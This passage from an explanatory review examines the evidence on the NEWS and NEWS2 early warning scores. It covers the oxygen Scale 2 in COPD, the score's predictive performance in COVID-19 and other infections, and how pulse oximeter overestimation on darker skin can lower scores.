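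Scale 2 reduced the share of measurement sets that scored 5 or more from about 43% to about 32% and lowered the sensitivity to 81%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, NEWS raised about 94 more false alarms than Scale 2 for each extra set it caught before a death. The alerts that Scale 2 removed therefore carried a risk of death of about 1%, close to the average for all sets in this group (1.2%), so they did little to show which patients were in danger. Their risk was still about five times that of sets that scored below 5 on NEWS.

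A hospital that wants the same sensitivity in every group could accept this loss, because 81% is still above the 72% in patients not at risk, but one that wants to miss as few deaths as possible may not. A patient missed on one set of observations may also be identified on a later one. The patients with documented failure had 44 sets each on average, and one who scored 4 at midnight may have scored 6 by morning.

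Three things limit confidence in this result. Staff in Portsmouth were already responding to NEWS, so some alerts that look false may have led to treatment that prevented a death, which would make NEWS look worse than it is. Two of the researchers had helped to develop or test the original NEWS. For the combined outcome of death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care, the AUROCs in the documented group were 0.835 for NEWS and 0.830 for NEWS2, a difference that could be due to chance.

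The database also had no record of new confusion, the other sign that NEWS2 added. Pimentel and colleagues argue that leaving confusion out isolates the effect of the oxygen scale. Echevarria and colleagues object that the result then doesn't test NEWS2. Both points are fair, but the comparison without confusion is more useful for the narrower question of whether Scale 2 helps.

### Fewer alerts, but only with wider use

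Echevarria and colleagues tested whether Scale 2 spares staff needless alerts. They compared three versions of the score, calculated on arrival, for 2,645 patients admitted to six UK hospitals with a flare-up of COPD. All had COPD confirmed by lung function tests, and 8.6% died in hospital.

| Version | Patients scoring 5 or more | AUROC for death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 74.7% | 0.65 |
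| NEWS2, with Scale 2 for patients with high carbon dioxide | 71.6% | 0.70 |
| NEWS2, with Scale 2 for every patient | 62.1% | 0.72 |

NEWS2 spared only about 3 patients in 100 an urgent review on arrival when used as the College recommends. Using Scale 2 for everyone with a flare-up avoided many more reviews, and Echevarria and colleagues recommend doing that. Among the roughly 1,000 patients who scored below 5 under that approach, nobody died on the same day and 3.5% died later in their stay. The absence of same-day deaths is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

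Part of the improvement in AUROC came from the points for new confusion. Without them, the AUROC of the version that used Scale 2 for everyone fell from 0.72 to 0.68, so the oxygen scale itself probably added about 0.03 to the AUROC of NEWS. This still conflicts with the Oxford and Portsmouth data, where Scale 2 lowered the AUROC by 0.02, but the two studies tested different things. Echevarria and colleagues used one score from arrival to predict death at any time in the stay, in patients who all had a flare-up. Pimentel and colleagues used every score to predict death within a day, in patients who might have had COPD on their record but been admitted for something else, such as a broken hip. Predicting death within a day is closer to the purpose of NEWS.

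The argument for using Scale 2 more widely is mainly about the risk of excess oxygen. British guidance tells staff to aim for 88–92% in most patients with COPD from the start, but under NEWS2 these patients stay on Scale 1 until a blood gas test shows high carbon dioxide. Patients whose carbon dioxide is normal remain on Scale 1, and Echevarria and colleagues argue that excess oxygen can harm them too.

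None of these studies can show whether Scale 2 makes oxygen treatment safer. Researchers calculated the scores afterwards from recorded vital signs, so the scores could not have affected how patients were given oxygen. Echevarria and colleagues called for a randomized trial but expected it to be hard to run.

Two studies compared the scores in patients seen by rapid response teams, who were already very ill. Tirkkonen, Karlsson and Skrifvars (2019), in *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale*, used notes and blood gas results to identify 104 confirmed cases among 886 patients in a Finnish hospital. The median score in these 104 cases was 9 on either scale, and neither version of the score ranked them well. Scale 2 therefore made no visible difference, but the group was too small to rule out a modest one. Thorén, Joelsson-Alm and colleagues (2021), in *The predictive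 power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2*, studied 898 patients in 26 Swedish hospitals and found AUROCs of 0.69 for NEWS and 0.67 for NEWS2 in predicting death within 24 hours. They didn't separately analyse the patients with high carbon dioxide, who are the only ones Scale 2 should affect.

### NEWS2 on a respiratory ward

Even with Scale 2 in use, a respiratory ward produces far more alerts than doctors respond to. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied 765 admissions to respiratory care in Nottingham in the second half of 2019. They looked at evenings, nights and weekends, when senior nurses review the alerts and decide which patients a doctor should see urgently.

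Of 35,991 sets of measurements, 24.9% scored 5 or more, but only 6.5% of those high scores led to an urgent medical review. Alerts would be somewhat less frequent on an ordinary ward, because the study included only patients for whom staff had logged at least one task for possible deterioration. Still, a score of 5 on this ward clearly didn't bring a doctor automatically, and a nurse decided whether one should come.

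The nurses' judgment seems to have added information beyond the score. About 15% of the urgent reviews were for patients who scored below 5. Overall, 58% of reviews led to a change in treatment, but only 38% did when the score was exactly 5, a smaller share than at scores above or below it. Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses sometimes called a doctor at 5 because the protocol required it, and at lower scores because they were worried.

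Nurses were also two to three times as likely to call a doctor when a patient's need for oxygen was rising as when it was stable at the same level. But a patient who goes from 1 litre of oxygen a minute to 15 with the same saturation keeps the same NEWS2 score. Researchers have built scores for respiratory patients that follow changes over time, as in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*.

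It is not known whether the unanswered alerts harmed patients. Among patients who never had an urgent out-of-hours review, 7.3% died in hospital, compared with 24.4% of those who had at least one. Some of the patients who died without a review may have had a plan not to escalate treatment, and others may have needed a review they didn't get.

*Investigating the discriminative value of Early Warning Scores* (Forster, Housley and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study from the same hospital trust, found that a locally adapted score was more specific but less sensitive than NEWS in respiratory patients. Scale 2 had the same trade-off in the Oxford patients. Forster and colleagues warned that lower sensitivity could mean missed chances to treat people, but added that the statistics don't account for nurses' own concerns or the time doctors have to respond.

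Castro-Portillo, Soriano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of early warning scores for predicting clinical worsening in COPD patients*, tested how well NEWS2 and four other scores predicted death within two days in patients with COPD whom ambulances brought to hospital. NEWS2 did less well in patients with a flare-up of COPD than in those with some other acute illness. The researchers advise ambulance crews to use it with care in a flare-up.

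### Choosing the wrong scale

Staff have to choose between the two scales every day, but no published study seems to have counted how often they choose wrongly.

Pimentel and colleagues simulated misuse of Scale 2 by applying it to all 202,094 admissions with no known risk of hypercapnic respiratory failure. Sensitivity at a threshold of 5 hardly changed, but the share of observation sets not followed by death that still scored 5 or more rose from 6.4% to 12.6%. This is probably because many of these patients were on oxygen with a normal saturation, for which Scale 2 adds up to 3 points.

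The average does not show the more dangerous error of using Scale 2 for a patient who belongs on Scale 1. If the patient in the worked example, whose oxygen saturation is 90% on air, has pneumonia but otherwise healthy lungs, this error lowers the score from 6 to 3, and staff are no longer required to call a doctor. Leaving a patient with confirmed hypercapnic respiratory failure on Scale 1 brings back the repeated alerts and gives staff a reason to turn up the oxygen.

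Critics and defenders of NEWS2 disagree about how much the chart is to blame when staff use the wrong oxygen scale. Hodgson and colleagues reported that NEWS2 was less sensitive than NEWS in predicting hospital deaths among patients with a COPD flare-up. Bryan Williams, who led the development of NEWS, replied that they had wrongly applied Scale 2 to all of these patients, and that the study showed a need for further education. A letter in response, *The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2)*, argued that if staff need training to avoid misusing the scale, then the scale creates a risk wherever the training hasn't happened. The letter has a point, since the people Williams accused of misapplying the scale were researchers studying it, and a nurse on a night shift has less time to check.

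Electronic charts can apply the right scale automatically only if the patient's record is correct. In the Nottingham data, Gonem and colleagues used Scale 2 for every set of measurements labelled "Chronic Respiratory Disease". That label is broader than the College's criterion, because most patients with chronic lung disease don't have hypercapnic respiratory failure. A hospital that stores blood gas results electronically could compare them with the scale in use for each patient and count how many patients are wrongly on each scale.

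## How well does NEWS predict deterioration in COVID-19 and other infections?

Repeated NEWS measurements rank the risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours about as well in patients with COVID-19 as in other patients. A single score on admission predicts deterioration over the next two weeks much less well. Researchers published both findings within three months of each other in the pandemic's first winter, and the results seemed contradictory.

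### Two studies that seem to disagree

Carr, Bendayan and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation and improvement of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for COVID-19*, studied 1,276 patients admitted with COVID-19 to one London hospital trust in March and April 2020. Within 14 days, 31% of them had died or gone to intensive care. Age and the first NEWS2 available in the 48 hours after admission together predicted this outcome with an AUROC of 0.700. Adding the rate of oxygen flow, the oxygen saturation itself and several blood tests raised it to 0.735. The researchers then tested NEWS2 and age on 6,237 patients elsewhere. The AUROC was between 0.623 and 0.729 at five other British trusts, 0.786 in Oslo and 0.815 in Wuhan. Carr and colleagues questioned whether NEWS2 was suitable for screening patients on admission.

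Kostakis, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *The performance of the National Early Warning Score*, reached a much more favourable conclusion in Portsmouth. For every complete set of vital signs that ward staff recorded, they checked whether the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. They compared patients who had a positive COVID-19 test in spring 2020 with four other groups from the same hospital.

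| Patients | Admissions | Sets followed by death or intensive care within 24 hours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020, positive test | 405 | 3.3% | 0.882 |
| Spring 2020, negative test | 1,716 | 1.6% | 0.875 |
| Spring 2020, no test | 2,686 | 0.6% | 0.876 |
| Spring 2019 | 6,523 | 0.7% | 0.842 |
| Spring 2018 | 6,273 | 0.8% | 0.894 |

The AUROC for patients with COVID-19 falls between those for the two springs before the pandemic. Kostakis and colleagues suggest that pressure on services, or the hospital's switch from NEWS to NEWS2 in February 2019, may have lowered the 2019 figure. The group that tested negative probably includes some people who had the virus, because the early tests missed many cases.

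In the large American comparison of NEWS across patient groups, NEWS did hardly any better in patients with COVID-19 (AUROC 0.793) than in all patients admitted from 2020 on (0.788). The overall AUROC was lower, at 0.766, but it includes admissions going back to 2009.

### How far ahead the score has to predict

The London study covered outcomes over the next 14 days and the Portsmouth study over the next 24 hours. In *Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology*, Scott, Tavaré and colleagues (2022) tested how much this difference matters by changing only the prediction window. They used the first NEWS2 of 1,071 patients with COVID-19 in four hospital trusts in the west of England. Its AUROC was 0.77 for death within two days, 0.70 within seven days and 0.65 within 30 days.

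In London, Carr and colleagues also found that shortening the prediction window from 14 days to three raised the AUROC of NEWS2 combined with age from 0.700 to 0.764.

The course of the illness helps to explain this. Half of the patients in the west of England had a first score of 0 to 2, and only 16% never scored higher later in their stay. Of those who started at 0 to 2, 19% died in hospital. Piacezzi, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19*, found a similar share among 356 patients from 2020 in São Paulo, where 8 of the 45 in the lowest NEWS2 band on arrival died. The low first scores were accurate when they were taken, but many of these patients got worse afterwards.

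*The Prognostic Accuracy of National Early Warning Score 2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies of 6,922 patients with COVID-19, but its results are of limited use. The text reports an AUROC of 0.86 for deterioration within 72 hours and 0.80 for deterioration at any time in the stay. The results table gives 0.82 for both, and the paper does not explain the difference. The table shows higher sensitivity for the 72-hour window (88% against 79%) but lower specificity (56% against 70%), which a lower threshold would produce even if the score ranked patients no better. The patients also differed, because the 72-hour figures came from five studies and the whole-stay figures from 12. Zhang and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high or unclear in 16 of the 18 studies.

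They also report that NEWS2 did better than the original NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.76, and credit the second oxygen scale (Scale 2). That is hard to believe, because staff in Portsmouth used Scale 2 for only 12 of 400 patients with COVID-19, and so few patients could hardly raise the AUROC by 0.06. The gap is more likely due to the two figures coming from largely different studies.

### One score or many

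A shorter prediction window accounts for part of the difference between London and Portsmouth, but London's AUROC of 0.764 at three days is still well below Portsmouth's 0.882. The Portsmouth researchers also used much more recent measurements. Their 405 admissions produced 14,703 sets of measurements, or about 36 each, so a patient who arrived with a score of 1 and reached 8 on the fifth day would contribute both scores.

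Scott and colleagues show that later scores can add useful information to the first. Among patients whose first score was 0 to 2, 19% died, compared with 4% of those whose highest score during the stay was 0 to 2. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of repeated scoring, because the highest score is known only once the stay is over. It also suggests that most of the patients who died after a first score of 0 to 2 later scored above 2.

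Counting many observation sets from one patient could inflate an AUROC, but it probably did not do so by much here. In the earlier Portsmouth comparison of surgical and medical patients, using one random set from each stay changed the AUROC by less than 0.03. Kostakis and colleagues' confidence intervals are probably too narrow, though, for the same reason as those in the American comparison.

A single NEWS2 score can predict death fairly well over a short period. In *Early Warning Scores in Patients with Suspected COVID-19 Infection in Emergency Departments*, Martín-Rodríguez, Martín-Conty and colleagues (2021) followed 663 patients, with a median age of 82, whom ambulances brought to a hospital in Valladolid, Spain, with suspected COVID-19. Among the 261 who tested positive, NEWS2 on arrival had an AUROC of 0.804 for death within two days.

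| Study | Score used | Outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues | First NEWS2 | Death within 30 days | 0.65 |
| Carr and colleagues | First NEWS2, with age | Death or intensive care within 14 days | 0.70 |
| Scott and colleagues | First NEWS2 | Death within 7 days | 0.70 |
| Carr and colleagues | First NEWS2, with age | Death or intensive care within 3 days | 0.76 |
| Scott and colleagues | First NEWS2 | Death within 2 days | 0.77 |
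| Martín-Rodríguez and colleagues | NEWS2 on arrival | Death within 2 days | 0.80 |
| Kostakis and colleagues | Every NEWS or NEWS2 | Death or intensive care within 24 hours | 0.88 |

The remaining difference between about 0.80 and 0.88 could come from repeating the score, the shorter 24-hour window, or the hospital. Researchers developed the forerunner of NEWS in Portsmouth, and a score usually performs best where it was developed. These studies can't distinguish between these explanations. The distinction hardly matters for a ward, because the College designed NEWS for staff to repeat at least every 12 hours, and the Portsmouth study comes closest to that use.

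### Comparing patients with COVID-19 only with each other

The patients in the London study may have been harder to rank by risk because they all had the same disease. But the Portsmouth patients with a positive test were also compared only with each other, and NEWS ranked them as well as it ranked a mixed hospital population. In Valladolid, the AUROC was lower in patients who tested positive than in those who tested negative (0.804 against 0.863), but the confidence intervals overlap widely because only 32 patients died in one group and 21 in the other.

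Case mix helps explain the spread among the hospitals that Carr and colleagues studied. The highest AUROC, 0.815, came from Wuhan, where 4% of patients died or went to intensive care within 14 days, compared with 30% to 42% at the British trusts. The median NEWS2 in Wuhan was 1. The median level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, was 2.3 mg/L there and 80 mg/L at the London trust. Many of the Wuhan patients were barely ill, which made them easy to rank below the few who were in danger. The higher AUROC therefore doesn't show that NEWS2 suits Chinese patients better than British ones.

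### What counts as deterioration

The London and Portsmouth studies both used death or intensive care as the outcome, so the choice of outcome can't explain much of the gap between their results. It still affects what the AUROC means. In the west of England, 331 patients died during their first admission, and only 40 of them had been in intensive care. The other 291 had not, because they or their doctors had decided against it or because they died first.

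Ruangsomboon, Phanprasert and colleagues (2023), in *The utility of the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score (REMS)*, found the same in five Thai emergency departments in 2021. Of 978 patients with COVID-19, 254 died in hospital, 163 of them with an order not to attempt resuscitation. A study that counted only intensive care or ventilation would have missed many of these deaths, the same problem as in patients over 80. Here the choice of outcome made little difference to the AUROC of NEWS on arrival, which was 0.732 for death in hospital and 0.718 for mechanical ventilation. REMS, which gives points for age, predicted death better, with an AUROC of 0.771, as it had among the oldest patients in Rome.

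A shorter window therefore accounts for a good part of the conflict between the two studies, and repeated scoring probably for much of the rest. Case mix explains differences between hospitals more than the difference between these two studies, and the outcome explains little.

### Similar ranking, different risk

Kostakis and colleagues concluded that NEWS needs no new weights or extra items for patients with COVID-19. But they based this conclusion on AUROCs alone, and a score of 5 may not carry the same risk in patients with the virus as in others. Observation sets from patients with a positive test were more than four times as likely to be followed by death or intensive care as those from spring 2019, although the median score was only 1 point higher. Scott and colleagues also cite research in which patients with COVID-19 died more often than other patients with the same NEWS2.

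In the west of England study, about 41 of the 1,071 patients died within two days. Based on the published percentages, about 24 of them had a first score of 5 or more, a sensitivity of 58%, and about 12 had a score of 7 or more. The PPV was 9.6% at a threshold of 5 and 12.0% at 7. A threshold of 3 would have identified about 36 of the 41 but flagged half of all patients.

Risk at a given score also varied between hospitals. Carr and colleagues used data from their London patients to turn NEWS2 and age into a probability of death or intensive care. The predicted risk was too low in Southampton and at Guy's and St Thomas', another London trust, and too high in Bristol and Birmingham. The overestimate in Birmingham may have arisen because patients there had a median score of 4, compared with 2 in the original London group, but were about as likely to die or go to intensive care (30%). Patients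 at Guy's and St Thomas' were 12 years younger than the original group, yet 40% died or went to intensive care, most of them within three days. Some may have arrived already needing intensive care.

With the blood tests added, the larger model ranked patients better at most sites but still underestimated the risk at most of them. Carr and colleagues looked for differences by sex in how each measurement related to the outcome and found none. Ethnicity was missing for a quarter of their patients. Adjusting for it in the others left the results much the same, but a separate AUROC for each ethnic group would be stronger evidence.

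### Two litres of oxygen or fifteen

NEWS2 doesn't account for how much extra oxygen a patient receives, which matters more in COVID-19 than in most illnesses. A patient on oxygen gets 2 points whether the flow is 2 litres a minute or 15. When the lungs get worse and staff increase the oxygen to bring the saturation back to its target, the points for both saturation and oxygen stay the same.

A patient on 2 litres of oxygen a minute, with a saturation of 96%, 18 breaths a minute and otherwise normal measurements, has a NEWS of 2. If his lungs fail further overnight and he needs 15 litres a minute to stay at 96%, his score is still 2 as long as his breathing rate and other measurements don't change. The guidance at that score is only to repeat the measurements within four to six hours, even though he now needs about as much oxygen as an ordinary mask can deliver.

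Patients with low oxygen saturation usually breathe faster, but those with COVID-19 often don't. Scott and colleagues found 57 patients whose first saturation was low enough to score 3 on NEWS, and 28 of them had a normal breathing rate. Pulse, blood pressure and temperature may also give little warning. *Trajectories of vital signs in patients with COVID-19*, a study of 373 patients in a British hospital, found that those who went on to need advanced breathing support or to die breathed faster and needed more and more oxygen, but their pulse rose only a little and their blood pressure and temperature hardly changed.

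Supplemental oxygen, which NEWS2 scores only as yes or no, was the best single predictor of death within two days among COVID-19 patients in the west of England. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for oxygen saturation, 0.64 for breathing rate and between 0.53 and 0.56 for the other items. The full NEWS2 reached 0.77. In Portsmouth, patients with the virus were on oxygen for 43% of their measurements, compared with 15% for patients in spring 2019. Those measurements already included the 2 points for oxygen, so this item could not raise the score further if a patient needed more.

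Carr and colleagues' results suggest that the oxygen flow rate adds predictive information to the NEWS2 total. A statistical procedure for choosing predictors of the three-day outcome kept only NEWS2 and the flow rate. The AUROC was 0.789, up from 0.764 for NEWS2 and age. The gain was larger at some other hospitals and small in Bristol and Oslo, but the AUROC fell at Guy's and St Thomas'. At least three-quarters of the patients there had a recorded flow of zero, which is odd for a group in which 40% died or went to intensive care, so poor records may explain the fall.

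These findings are consistent with the AUROC of 0.882 in Portsmouth. Most patients who deteriorate show it in more than one vital sign, so NEWS can perform excellently on average across thousands of observation sets even if it does not rise for some of the patients in most danger.

### The College's advice

Hospitals noticed the problem early in the pandemic. HSIB, which then investigated safety risks in the English NHS, took up a report that staff on general wards were struggling to recognize deterioration in patients with COVID-19. The *National Intelligence Report*, a summary by the NHS pharmacy service SPS, describes the concern as over-reliance on early warning scores in a number of trusts, without regard to other signs.

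The Royal College of Physicians responded on 1 July 2020 with *NEWS2 and deterioration in COVID-19*, which kept NEWS2 in use but said that any increase in a patient's need for oxygen should prompt a call to a competent clinical decision maker. Staff should also take measurements at least hourly until that review happens. In December, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine repeated the warning in *NEWS2 and oxygen requirement* (2020) and called a rapidly rising need for oxygen a trigger in its own right.

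This advice is sensible and would have brought a doctor to the patient in the example. But it does not change the total score, which stays at 2, so an electronic chart that sends alerts only on the total will not send one, and someone has to notice that the flow has changed. The advice covers every increase, including one from 1 litre to 2, and the College published no estimate of how many extra calls this would cause. Most patients in the studies from spring 2020 had left hospital before the advice came out, so the results reflect care without it.

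The advice also covers only COVID-19, although the score is calculated the same way for any other pneumonia. *Oxygen therapy in early warning scores*, a systematic review, makes this point about every score that treats oxygen as yes or no, including the national scores of Ireland and New Zealand. The Nottingham nurses were already allowing for this in other lung diseases when they called doctors more often for patients whose oxygen need was rising.

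### Do findings from 2020 still hold?

Most of these patients caught the virus before there was a vaccine. NEWS should still predict events within a day better than later ones, because it does so in hospital patients generally. The oxygen problem will remain as long as the chart gives the same 2 points for supplemental oxygen at any flow rate.

The risks found for each score probably don't apply to patients now. In the west of England 26% of patients died, and a hospital should not expect patients with a first score of 0 to 2 to die as often now as they did then. Vaccination and earlier infection have made severe illness less common, treatment has improved, and a patient who tests positive today is more likely to be in hospital for some other reason. Carr and colleagues' probabilities were already wrong at another London trust in the same spring, so they are unlikely to fit patients several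 years later.

There is little direct evidence on vaccinated patients. Patel, Maruthananth and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Systems for Acute Respiratory Infections*, include a study from Spain and Argentina in which NEWS2 had an AUROC of 0.677 in vaccinated patients and 0.648 in unvaccinated ones, so there is no sign that the score works worse after vaccination. The American comparison included nearly 50,000 admissions with COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023, many of them after vaccines arrived, and NEWS ranked those patients as well as it ranked others. Because the comparison pooled all four years, it can't show whether the AUROC changed over time.

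### Other infections

Infections in general show the same difference between a single early score and repeated scores. *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), by the team that pooled the COVID-19 studies, combined 21 studies of 107,008 patients with suspected or confirmed infection outside intensive care. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.70 for death in hospital or within about a month, and 15 of the studies used a score from admission. Despite the title, the abstract concludes that the accuracy of NEWS is good. An AUROC of 0.70 over such a long period is compatible with NEWS predicting short-term deterioration well.

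The most worrying result in this analysis was that NEWS performed worse in studies of older patients. In the five studies of patients aged 70 or over, the AUROC was 0.63 and the sensitivity 55%, compared with 0.72 and 72% in the other 16. But Zhang and colleagues compared separate studies, not older and younger patients in the same hospital. The studies also differed in how ill their patients were, which could account for some of the apparent effect of age. The AUROC was 0.66 in studies where at least a tenth of patients died and 0.73 where fewer did. The sensitivities are even harder to compare because the researchers used whichever threshold worked best in each study, and these ranged from 5 to 8.

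NEWS also ranked older patients less well in the Dutch emergency departments, but on American wards, with a 24-hour window, its performance did not fall with age. It seems likely that an early score predicts survival of the whole illness less well for older patients than for younger ones, and that much of this difference disappears over a single day.

*Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* studied about 1.5 million admissions in California and Illinois, using the highest score each patient reached before the outcome. With this more recent information, NEWS had an AUROC for death in hospital of 0.87 in California and 0.86 in Illinois, across patients with and without infection. A threshold of 6 identified 87% to 89% of the patients who died and flagged 36% to 37% of all patients. The older SIRS criteria, which doctors long used to screen for sepsis, identified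 about as many of the patients who died but flagged half of all patients.

In patients with suspected infection, NEWS beat four other scores, including two that doctors use specifically for infection. However, a threshold of 5 would flag many patients who survive. The median highest score among patients with suspected infection, who made up a third of the total, was 6, so at least half of them would have reached 5 at some point in their stay. In California, 5.5% of patients with suspected infection died. Even if all of them had first scored 5 or more, at most 11% of the flagged patients would have died.

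The choice of outcome may also explain why NEWS did so poorly in the patients without suspected infection. For them, the study counted transfers to intensive care as well as deaths, and transfers far outnumbered deaths. Patients without infection may often go to intensive care for reasons that hardly show in their vital signs, such as close monitoring after a procedure, whereas an infection severe enough for intensive care usually disturbs breathing, pulse or temperature first.

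The warning time could also be short. Among Californian patients who reached a score of 6 and later died or went to intensive care, the median time from that score to the outcome was 5.7 hours, and a quarter had about 3 hours or less. In Illinois the median was 9.2 hours. A hospital that measures vital signs every 12 hours in patients who score 0 could miss most of that time.

Some hospitals also use NEWS2 to recognize sepsis, which is a different task from predicting deterioration. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the National Early Warning Score 2 for diagnosing bacterial sepsis*, tested it on 120 patients with suspected bacterial infection in a Vietnamese military hospital. NEWS2 had an AUROC of 0.75 for telling the 83 patients with sepsis from the others, and a threshold of 5 had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 73%. Part of this agreement arises because the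 definition of sepsis uses blood pressure, consciousness and oxygen levels, which are also part of NEWS2. Only one of the 83 patients with sepsis went to intensive care and 78 recovered, so there was too little deterioration to show how well a score of 5 would have predicted it.

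## Can errors in the measurements and records hide or create group differences?

Every test of NEWS compares recorded scores with recorded outcomes, and either record can be wrong more often for one group than for another. Pulse oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin, and nurses record no score for many patients who look well. Most studies count a transfer to intensive care as deterioration, but doctors decide who gets one. If an alert prompts staff to treat a patient in time, the patient may never deteriorate, and the alert then looks like a false alarm. Any of these problems can make a score seem fairer or less fair than it is.

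### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in skin, probably interferes with the light. To find the true saturation, staff have to test blood from an artery.

An American study drew wide attention to the problem in 2020. It compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes, in two sets of hospital patients. In the first set, when the oximeter showed 92–96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In the second set, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

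Most later studies found an error in the same direction. The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation of arterial oxygen saturation* included 44 studies, and 30 of them found that oximeters were more likely to overestimate saturation in people with darker skin, though often by a small amount. *Impact of ethnicity on the accuracy of measurements of oxygen saturations* (Bangash, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) compared oximeter readings with true saturation in 16,818 admissions to four Birmingham hospitals. Readings were 0.8 percentage points higher in Black patients and 0.5 points higher in Asian patients than in White patients with the same true saturation.

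Pulse oximeter errors can hide low oxygen levels, and they did so more often in Black patients than in White patients. Among patients with an oximeter reading of 94% or more, 8.7% of Black patients and 6.1% of White patients had a true oxygen saturation below 94%. The gap was wider among patients whose true saturation was below 94%. The oximeter showed 94% or more for 49% of the Black patients in this group and 31% of the White patients, though the 49% figure is based on only 105 people.

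The best recent measurements come from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), which tested five finger-clip models on 903 patients in English intensive care units. The NHS had supplied these models to COVID-19 patients at home. The researchers measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on recorded ethnicity, and took each reading immediately before the blood sample it was compared with. Depending on the model, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the share of readings above 94% ranged from 1% to 27% across the models on light skin, and from 8% to 62% on dark skin. False alarms were rarer on dark skin, so the effect resembles setting a lower saturation threshold for an alert.

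Martin and colleagues didn't test hospital oximeters, which are usually better than the cheap devices they studied. However, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more undetected low oxygen in Black patients on the general wards of American veterans' hospitals, the kind of ward NEWS is for. Current standards might not catch the problem. The international standard for oximeters requires tests on only 10 people and sets no requirement for skin tone. Draft American guidance from January 2025 recommends testing at least 150 people with varied skin tones, but would allow a difference of 1.5 percentage points, the largest that Martin and colleagues found.

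### How many NEWS2 points the error removes

Points on Scale 1 fall in steps, from 3 at a saturation of 91% or less to 0 at 96% or more. The table shows what happens when the oximeter reads too high.

| True saturation | Correct points | Reads 1 percentage point too high | Reads 2 too high | Reads 3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 93% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

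Overestimating oxygen saturation by 1 percentage point lowers the NEWS2 score by one point at true saturations of 91%, 93% and 95%, which are at the top of their scoring bands, but does not change it at 92% or 94%. An overestimate of 2 percentage points lowers the score by one point at every saturation from 91% to 95%. An overestimate of 3 lowers it by two points at 91% and 93%, and by one point at 92%, 94% and 95%.

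A patient with a true saturation of 91% on air, 22 breaths a minute, a pulse of 96 and otherwise normal signs has a correct total of 6, which requires an urgent review. A saturation reading of 93% lowers the total to 5, which still requires an urgent review, but a reading of 94% lowers it to 4, which does not.

The average difference in oximeter error between groups is nearer 1 percentage point than 3, so most patients with darker skin would lose one NEWS2 point or none because of it. But the error varies a great deal between patients, and it seems to grow as oxygen falls. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups* (Crooks, West and colleagues, 2022) cites the same team's earlier finding that at true saturations of 85–89%, readings averaged 5.4 percentage points too high in patients from ethnic groups other than White and 2.4 too high in White patients. With those average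 errors, a patient at 89% would show about 94% and score 1 if from an ethnic group other than White, but about 91% and score 3 if White.

For a patient on Scale 2 who is receiving oxygen, an overestimated saturation can raise the score instead of lowering it. A true saturation of 91% is within the target range and scores 0, but a reading of 94% scores 1. The high reading also gives staff a reason to turn the oxygen down when the patient's true saturation is already on target.

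The Independent Review of Equity in Medical Devices (2024), set up by the British government, advises clinicians to watch trends in oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin instead of acting on fixed thresholds alone. NEWS2 scores saturation by fixed thresholds, so clinicians following this advice need to look at the readings over time as well as the total score. Trends help if an oximeter's error stays constant, but if it overestimates more as saturation falls, a drop from 95% to 89% will look smaller than it is.

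### Has anyone measured the effect on NEWS2 itself?

No published study seems to have calculated NEWS2 for the same patients from both oximeter and arterial blood oxygen readings and compared the results by skin tone. The Independent Review of Equity in Medical Devices includes a diagram in which undetected low oxygen leads to a wrong NEWS2 on the ward, no visit from the critical care team and no admission to intensive care. The diagram calls the score "over-estimated", but a saturation reading that is too high makes the score too low. The diagram shows a plausible way for patients to be harmed, but not how often this happens.

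Crooks and colleagues provide the closest evidence, from the last measurements of 748 patients with COVID-19 before a Nottingham hospital moved them to intensive care.

| | White | Black or mixed | Indian or Pakistani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 420 | 48 | 53 |
| Median oximeter reading | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Median arterial saturation | 94.4% | 93.0% | 91.6% |
| Mean breaths per minute | 26 | 31 | 30 |

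The oximeter showed no difference between the groups, although the Black and Asian patients had less oxygen in their blood and were breathing faster. NEWS2 would have missed most of this difference. It gives the maximum of 3 points for 25 or more breaths a minute, so 26 and 31 score the same. An alert patient receiving oxygen, with the average measurements of any of the three groups, would score 7. If the arterial saturation replaced the oximeter reading, the total would stay at 7 for the White patient and rise to 8 for the Black and Asian patients.

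The groups are small, and about a quarter of the patients had no arterial result. Other things could also have delayed the transfer of Black and Asian patients. But a larger study, *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen to guide medical treatment decisions* (Crooks, West and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern earlier in the illness. Among 7,930 patients with COVID-19, the median oximeter reading when staff first recorded giving oxygen was 96% in each of the White, Black and Asian groups. At that point, Black patients were taking 1.6 more breaths a minute than White patients of the same age and sex, and Asian patients were taking 1.3 more.

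If falsely high saturation readings delay oxygen treatment, the error affects the score twice. A patient may miss a point for low saturation and also the 2 points that NEWS2 gives for receiving oxygen.

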